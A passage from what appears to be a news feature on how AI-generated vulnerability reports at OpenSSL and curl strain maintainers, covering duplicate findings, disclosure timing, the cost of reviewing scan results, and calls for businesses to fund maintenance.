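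The duplicates at OpenSSL and curl support him, but other evidence doesn't. In August, AISLE sent curl 29 findings just after two leading AI tools had found nothing new, so different tools don't all find the same flaws. A second finder is known for only one of the twelve January flaws in OpenSSL, although the tools have improved since. Both projects still keep High-severity flaws private. For a flaw that could let an attacker take over a server, even a few weeks' head start may protect many users.

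Valsorda makes an exception for reporters the maintainers already trust. AISLE probably qualifies at OpenSSL and curl, where it has worked with the same people for more than a year. That trust may matter more when reports are numerous than it did in January, because a maintainer with 70 messages has to choose which to read first.

### Patches or people

AISLE had anticipated part of the problem. In February, Fort conceded that "even high-quality findings create extra work", because someone has to verify the flaw, review a patch, coordinate the disclosure and publish a release. He expected that if AI multiplied the findings while the number of maintainers stayed the same, maintainers would burn out and security would not necessarily improve. He called for better ways to detect duplicates and coordinate many disclosures at once, and for AI that helps write the fixes, which he acknowledged was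 a large part of what AISLE was building.

Patches help, but at curl, assessing a report usually takes longer than fixing the problem. Some of the patches that came with Anthropic's findings were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through the long report and write the fix. At OpenSSL, a patch is no use for a report that turns out to be wrong, and of limited use for one that describes a known problem.

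Fort also thought that AI would favor defenders in the end, because the hard part had always been finding what to fix. Caswell's experience at OpenSSL was the opposite, as searching code for flaws had become cheap while engineers who could judge the results remained scarce. Slides that Stenberg presented in October include an extreme example from Contrast Security. An AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 in labour, about 400 times as much as the scan. Contrast sells security tools and has an interest in the comparison, but the arithmetic is sound, and the estimate excludes the cost of fixing any flaws.

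Caswell argues that businesses should fund the maintainers of software they depend on, as part of their own resilience and not as charity. He writes that new security regulations can set standards but can't maintain software. Companies invested more in such projects after Heartbleed, the 2014 flaw that exposed the memory of servers using OpenSSL, and he fears that they are forgetting why. He praises Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency, which has supported the OpenSSL Foundation, and would like to see similar discussions in Britain.

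Caswell runs a foundation that depends on outside support, so he would probably ask for money even in a year with few reports. But his figures are a stronger argument than an appeal to gratitude. The number of reports OpenSSL received each month grew almost eightfold in about a year, and training an engineer to judge whether a flaw in cryptographic code is exploitable takes much longer than that.
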